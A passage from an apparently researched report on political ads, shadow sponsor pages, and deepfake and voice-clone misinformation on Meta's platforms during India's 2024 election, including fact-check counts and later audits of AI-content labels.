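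These 22 pages had spent ₹88.3 million (about $1.06 million), nearly 22% of the ₹407.7 million spent by all political advertisers in India on Meta's platforms. That figure excludes shadow pages for other parties and any outside the top 100. The researchers tried the phone numbers and email addresses the pages had given, but nobody answered. They also collected 36 ads they considered hateful or misleading from 15 of the pages. Those ads had 65 to 66 million impressions in total. The main findings are about spending and hate speech, and they do not show how many of the ads used AI.

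In its 13 May response, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta responds to allegations of content moderation failures* (2024), Meta accepted part of the complaint about who was behind the ads but rejected the complaint about their content. It said it had acted against two of the pages, Ulta Chashma and MemeXpress, and against "the violating ads on them". It had also barred 14 accounts and administrators from running ads until they provided more identification. But it had reviewed "the 38 ads in the report" and found that their content did not break its advertising standards. The study counts 36 ads, and Meta did not explain the difference.

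The action did not stop the network. Alt News linked 14 pages to Ulta Chashma and found that they had spent about ₹104.6 million by the end of May. One of them, Siyasat Di Baat, ran its first ad on 16 May, three days after Meta's statement, under the sponsor name "Ulta Chashmaa". Alt News found no organisation with that name in the records of India's corporate affairs ministry or in other public sources. The Wire reported that Alt News sent its findings to Meta, which replied on 5 June that the sponsor lines did not break its disclosure policy.

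Meta's procedures made this possible. An Indian advertiser could put either an organisation's name or the page's name in the "Paid for by" line. A page had to be at least 30 days old to use its own name, but an administrator could lend an approved line from one page to another. New pages in the network borrowed "Ulta Chashmaa" and started advertising at once, then often switched to their own names after 30 days, but neither kind of name showed voters who was paying.

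Other parties and candidates also advertised through pages that voters might not connect with them. In *Unseen Hands*, an investigation for the fact-checking site NewsMeter, Dheeshma (2024) found about 11 pages promoting the YSR Congress Party, which then governed Andhra Pradesh, and none named the party or its consultancy in their sponsor lines. In Kerala, a marketing agency confirmed that it ran two neutral-looking pages for the campaign of Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister who had publicly explained the government's AI advisory in March. Change4TVM ran ads under the agency's name, while TVM Talks ran them under the page's own name. An analyst at the agency said promoting a candidate through third parties was more effective than using the candidate's own page.

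Hidden sponsorship weakens the AI rule, which depends on advertisers telling the truth and having something to lose if they don't. A party that ran an undisclosed deepfake under its own name would risk embarrassment and a complaint to the Election Commission, while the owners of a page with a dead phone number risk much less and can open another page. Journalists also cannot ask an unknown sponsor whether a clip is genuine. Alt News noted that the Ad Library has no tool for connecting pages that share a sponsor line, which makes it hard for outsiders to spot a repeat offender using several pages.

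Meta knows more than the public about who runs political ads, because it verifies advertisers' identities and can see who administers each page. It used that knowledge when it demanded more identification from the 14 accounts and administrators. In principle, it could apply the penalty for repeated non-disclosure to a person or a whole network, although a party could still hire new people.

Separately from Meta's own checks, India's Election Commission requires advertisers to get its approval before running paid political ads on social media. Its criteria prohibit attacks on religions. The London Story could not establish whether Meta was asking advertisers for proof of that approval.

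Since June 2026, Meta has relied somewhat less on advertisers' honesty. It now checks ads for provenance signals from other companies' AI tools, as it already did for organic posts. In both cases, the check misses material from tools that add no such signals. Viewers have to open a menu to see the resulting "AI info" label, and Pavón warned that the arrangement may vary between regions. In the same policy revision, Meta narrowed what advertisers must declare from anything "digitally created or altered" to material from other companies' generative AI tools. Under the new wording, a political advertiser no longer has to declare a realistic cheapfake made with ordinary editing software.

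## How much deceptive AI content was found, and whether it was labelled

Ekō's ad test could not measure how much deceptive AI material Indians were seeing. Fact-checkers and academics who tried to count it in ordinary posts and WhatsApp messages found far less than they had expected. The most common kind was voice clones, which Meta's labelling was poorly suited to catching.

### The counts

The most detailed count comes from the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, whose *2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024) sorts the 258 election fact-checks the site published in English, Hindi and Bangla between 1 March and 31 May. Twelve (4.7%) involved AI, of which nine were voice clones and three were deepfakes. By comparison, 111 (43%) dealt with old or unrelated photos and videos passed off as current, and 53 with cropped, edited or morphed images or footage. BOOM later gave a total of 307, but it published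 nearly 50 of those well after the vote, so 258 is the better total for the campaign.

The other figures come from quite different sources. Syed Nazakat, who coordinated the Shakti collective, gave its AI share in an interview with Nyariki for Poynter, a journalism institute. The collective was a Google-funded project in which about 50 newsrooms shared and translated fact-checks. Meta's figure comes from Clegg (2024), *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur, counted the deepfakes that a detection team there had processed. Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University studied viral WhatsApp messages before the election in *Generative AI and Political Discourse* (cited here as Garimella), and gave a rough estimate for the election itself in Context's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies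 in India* (2024).

| Source | Period | Base | AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOOM, in Jacob | March to May 2024 | 258 election fact-checks | 12 (4.7%) |
| Shakti, in Nyariki | April to June 2024 | the collective's fact-checks, over 6,600 in all | 2% |
| Meta, in Clegg | election periods in 2024 | all fact-checked misinformation, 11 major elections pooled | under 1% |
| IIT Jodhpur, in Jacob | three months around the election | no total given | 800 to 1,000 deepfakes |
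| WhatsApp sample, in Garimella | August to October 2023 | over 2,000 viral items | fewer than 12 (under 0.6%) |
| WhatsApp estimate, in Context | 2024 election | no total given | "maybe 1%" |

The estimates differ partly because of definitions. Jacob listed voice clones separately from deepfakes, and counting only the three deepfakes would give 1.2% instead of 4.7%. Shakti's 2% would be roughly 130 fact-checks, some of them probably about the same fakes, since several organisations contributed to one repository. Logically Facts (2024) debunked 224 pieces of misinformation between 1 February and 4 June and likewise found that cheapfakes, edited videos and old footage were the most common.

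Meta's figure needs the most care because Clegg compared ratings of AI content about elections, politics and social topics with all fact-checked misinformation, which presumably included health rumours and scams. If so, AI's share of political misinformation alone would be higher. Clegg also didn't give the number of ratings or a figure for India. The low share is believable because the independent counts are low too. But a small number of ratings doesn't show that Meta's existing policies "proved sufficient", as Clegg concluded. That would take evidence of what Meta did with the fakes on its platforms.

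Vatsa's team processed at most 2% of the 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes it had expected. That percentage is relative to a forecast, so it doesn't measure how common deepfakes were. The team's count was still much larger than BOOM's twelve, which suggests that fact-checkers wrote about only some of the fakes in circulation, although it may include repeats and clips unrelated to politics.

The 2023 WhatsApp sample is a baseline from before the campaign. About 400 people in rural India donated messages from over 1,000 groups, and Garimella examined the items that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times". The few AI items included pictures of an imaginary railway station in Ayodhya, passed off as the real one. *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* (Gupta and Mathews, 2024) cites a similar study of 1,858 viral messages in Uttar Pradesh, 1% of which contained AI content. It gives no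 dates for the study, so that can't be treated as election data either.

In *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, Nemani and Garimella describe better data from the campaign: 5.5 million WhatsApp messages from April to September 2024, donated by 3,127 people in Uttar Pradesh. They sorted a sample by topic and looked for misleading and hateful claims, but not for signs of AI. Their models recognised political content fairly well but were unreliable at spotting misleading claims.

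### What the counts leave out

None of these percentages measures how much of what voters saw was AI fakes. A fake that reaches ten million people and one that reaches a few thousand may each lead to a single fact-check. Fact-checkers also choose what to work on, and may favour AI fakes because they are new or avoid them because they take longer to verify. It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the percentages.

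Meta could not scan encrypted chats, which leaves a large gap in the evidence on deceptive AI content. About 65% of the political messages in Nemani and Garimella's sample were images or videos. Roughly a tenth of the political videos were marked "forwarded many times", compared with about 1% of all messages. Deepfakes use the same format as the political material that spread most readily in these chats. Fact-checks did not necessarily stop fakes from spreading there. Garimella told Context that 40% of the viral content people were forwarding had already been fact-checked many times.

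Voice clones are probably undercounted because detection tools struggle with AI speech, while real content wrongly flagged as AI would inflate the figures. Garimella found no AI-written text in the 2023 sample, but acknowledged that such text is hard to recognise.

The main finding still looks sound. If BOOM had missed two AI fakes for every one it caught, AI would still have made up only about 13% of its fact-checks, far behind old and unrelated footage. But the counts can't rule out that a few AI fakes reached a great many people.

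### The actor deepfakes and the Amit Shah video

Two of the best-known fakes showed the Bollywood actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh appearing to criticise Modi and endorse Congress. The videos went viral, according to Pasricha's *AI, deepfakes, social media influencers* (2024). *Deepfakes during elections* (Forum on Information and Democracy, 2024) reports that both actors complained to the police that the clips were deepfakes made without their consent. Gupta and Mathews wrote that there had been no official update on the complaints by late September.

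It is unclear what Meta did about these videos. Some takedowns followed, but Clegg did not mention the videos in Meta's year-end review, and Gupta and Mathews do not report any action by Meta. Fact-checking was the remaining option, because the AI label is unlikely to have helped much. The videos were circulating before 6 May, when Meta was only beginning to apply the label.

The Amit Shah video was a different kind of fake, made by doctoring real footage. During the 2023 state election campaign in Telangana, the home minister had promised to scrap the quota for Muslims there. In the doctored video, he seemed to promise that if the BJP returned to power, it would end quotas for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes, the groups that India's quota system is chiefly meant to help. Context reported that hundreds of social media users shared it.

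Jacob classed the video as doctored footage and left it out of the twelve AI cases. Context also called it a cheapfake. The distinction was less clear in public debate. The Arunachal Times grouped the video with the actor clips when covering the Election Commission's directions on deepfakes, and Modi complained that people were using AI to distort speeches by senior BJP leaders.

How the video was made hardly mattered to a voter, since the false promise was the same, but it determined which of Meta's safeguards applied. If BOOM and Context are right, the AI label did not cover the video, just as it did not cover the Biden clip. A fact-checker could have rated the video "Altered", but Context does not report whether anyone did or whether Meta took any other action.

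Context checked how Facebook treated other debunked videos and found many with the wrong warning or none. One clip, edited so that Modi appeared to ask people to vote for a rival party, was rated "Partly False", which is meant for posts with "some factual inaccuracies", when "Altered" would have been accurate. Meta was not necessarily responsible for all of this, because its partners choose the ratings. A missing warning could mean that no partner had rated the post, or that Meta had failed to match it to a copy already rated by a partner. Context gave no totals, so the size of the problem is unknown. Pratik Sinha of the fact-checking site Alt News, who doubted that the labelling was effective, called on Meta to release data on its fact-checking programmes.

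### Unlabelled posts on party pages

On 31 May, the day before the last phase of voting, BOOM published Chowdhury's review of AI posts by political parties and their proxy pages on Facebook and Instagram. Chowdhury found an AI notice on only a few of them. The review gave examples but no total, so the labelling rate can't be calculated from it. Some of the posts also predated the labels, including a February video from the Congress party in which an AI likeness of Modi sang.

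Several of the unlabelled posts came from Inse Na Ho Payega, a page that put opposition leaders' faces on actors' bodies. Varahe Analytics, a consultancy hired by the BJP, ran this page and another called Paltu Paltan. Congress also had proxy pages, including Badlaav Ki Aandhi, which mocked Modi's remarks on global warming by putting his face on Albert Einstein and Isaac Newton without a label.

Much of this was obvious satire, as Chowdhury said, describing "only sparse use for deceptive purposes". Viewers could tell without a label that depictions of Modi as Einstein were not real. Modi himself shared a crude AI video of him dancing and wrote that he had enjoyed it. When Clegg introduced Meta's labelling plans in February 2024, he said the aim was to identify "photorealistic content", according to a statement quoted by the news site Indicator. An unlabelled, cartoonish dance clip is therefore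 weak evidence that the system failed.

That defence is less convincing for the voice clones. Modi had accused Rahul Gandhi of going quiet about the industrialists Gautam Adani and Mukesh Ambani because they were supporting Congress. Paltu Paltan then posted a video that used a clone of Gandhi's voice to make him appear to admit this. The text on the video read "Haters will say this is AI", which some viewers would take as a hint that the clip was fake and others as a claim that it was real. Many would not have known that a BJP consultancy ran the page. Chowdhury noted that posts like these also escaped fact-checking. A clip that passed as a joke could therefore avoid both of Meta's main safeguards.

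### Voice clones and labels built for images

The tipline's Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU) saw much the same pattern as BOOM. Its head, Pamposh Raina, told Context that most of the manipulated content people flagged was made with simple methods. Raina wrote after the election that, among content that did use AI, the unit saw fewer deepfakes and more videos with synthetic audio. Many were cheapfakes that combined an AI voice with visuals made without generative AI.

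Jacob describes two videos that circulated on Facebook and X days before Delhi voted. They combined fake graphics with cloned voices of Hindi news anchors to suggest that Mahabal Mishra, an Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) candidate, was ahead in opinion polls. The videos were close to the worst case for Meta's labels, which depended on AI indicators in images or on uploaders declaring their use of AI. Graphics made with ordinary software carry no AI indicator, and declaring the cloned voices would have exposed the deception.

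Individual audio clips could be checked with detection tools. When a supposed phone call between the AAP politician Swati Maliwal and the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee spread that month, BOOM ran it through two such tools, and both identified it as AI-generated. Checking every upload to Facebook this way would be much harder, because even a small error rate would mean false labels on a huge number of genuine recordings. Still, in June 2025 Meta's Oversight Board called the company's enforcement of its manipulated-media policy inconsistent and urged it to invest in technology to identify and label altered audio and video, Kroet (2025) reported.

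### Why creators made the AI obvious

Vatsa said there were few deepfakes because most deepfake research had focused on English, and making good fakes in Hindi or other Indian languages took money and dedicated teams. The Forum on Information and Democracy, which worked with Nazakat's company DataLEADS, gave much the same reasons.

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, put more weight on law and reputation. In June 2024 they interviewed 37 people in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai, including political consultants, influencers, advertisers, fact-checkers, journalists and lawyers. The content creators among them mostly wanted to persuade people, which didn't require fooling anyone. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, described making an AI image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was not real. Shrivastav thought people who already accepted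 the message did not care.

Being open about their use of AI also protected the creators. A deceptive portrayal could bring a defamation charge, and one influencer had become more careful about facts after an arrest. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who founded an AI start-up, began adding a visible watermark after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national outcry. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a popular Instagram page and a marketing firm, feared losing future work if anyone caught him doing something shady on the page.

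The social explanation fits the voice clones better. If language had been the main barrier, clones of Hindi news anchors should have been rare too. There was also demand for deception. Gupta and Mathews report that one AI expert turned down numerous requests from politicians for unethical deepfakes, including invented audio of opponents' gaffes. Cost and language may still have held back convincing video, especially in smaller languages. The interviews are also limited because people who had made malicious fakes were unlikely to tell researchers.

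Legal and reputational risks also deter only people who can be identified. Daepp and colleagues found that they did little to deter anonymous accounts that could change their names and start again, much like the shadow advertisers in the Ad Library.

They also argue that the word "deepfake", which they use only for derogatory AI portrayals that viewers aren't meant to recognise as AI, led fact-checkers and officials to prepare for too narrow a problem. Their definition excludes flattering images of Modi with religious symbols, open parodies, and speeches dubbed into other languages by AI with the candidates' permission. It also excludes uses of AI that don't portray anyone. One influencer said ChatGPT could write more varied captions than a hired person, which made a paid hashtag campaign harder for fact-checkers to recognise. Consultants could also use AI to tailor videos to viewers' caste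 and occupation.

Meta's pledges were of little use against these methods. Its labels covered images, video and audio, but not AI-written captions. A fact-checker cannot rate a post false if it makes no false claim, even when hundreds of similar posts create a misleading impression of public support.

### Later audits of Meta's labels

Outside tests suggest that labelling remained patchy long after the election, even for images. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), the research group AI Forensics found labels on only three of 13 Instagram posts that contained AI imagery. That sample is tiny, but most posts in a larger test also went unlabelled. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169, about a third. Meta regularly failed to label content made with its own AI tools.

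Indicator ran the test again in 2026 and reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* that Instagram labelled 15 of 105 AI images, or 14%. That was the worst result of the five platforms, and Instagram was the only one that had not improved. Part of the problem was that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials, a widely used form of provenance metadata, to images and videos made on its meta.ai site. Meta sits on the steering committee of the industry group that promotes the standard.

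Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) got a better result with their own test uploads in *Drowning in AI Slop*. Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube together labelled 61% of the AI-made test posts that carried standard provenance signals. Among real posts on sensitive subjects such as elections and public health, the platforms labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified. Those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Both percentages pool the four platforms, so they do not show that Instagram had improved since Indicator's test.

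These audits were not about India, so they cannot show how many Indian posts went unlabelled in May 2024. But they make it hard to blame the missing labels on the system being only a few weeks old. Indicator's test was also fairly easy, because it used images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had all promised to mark their output.
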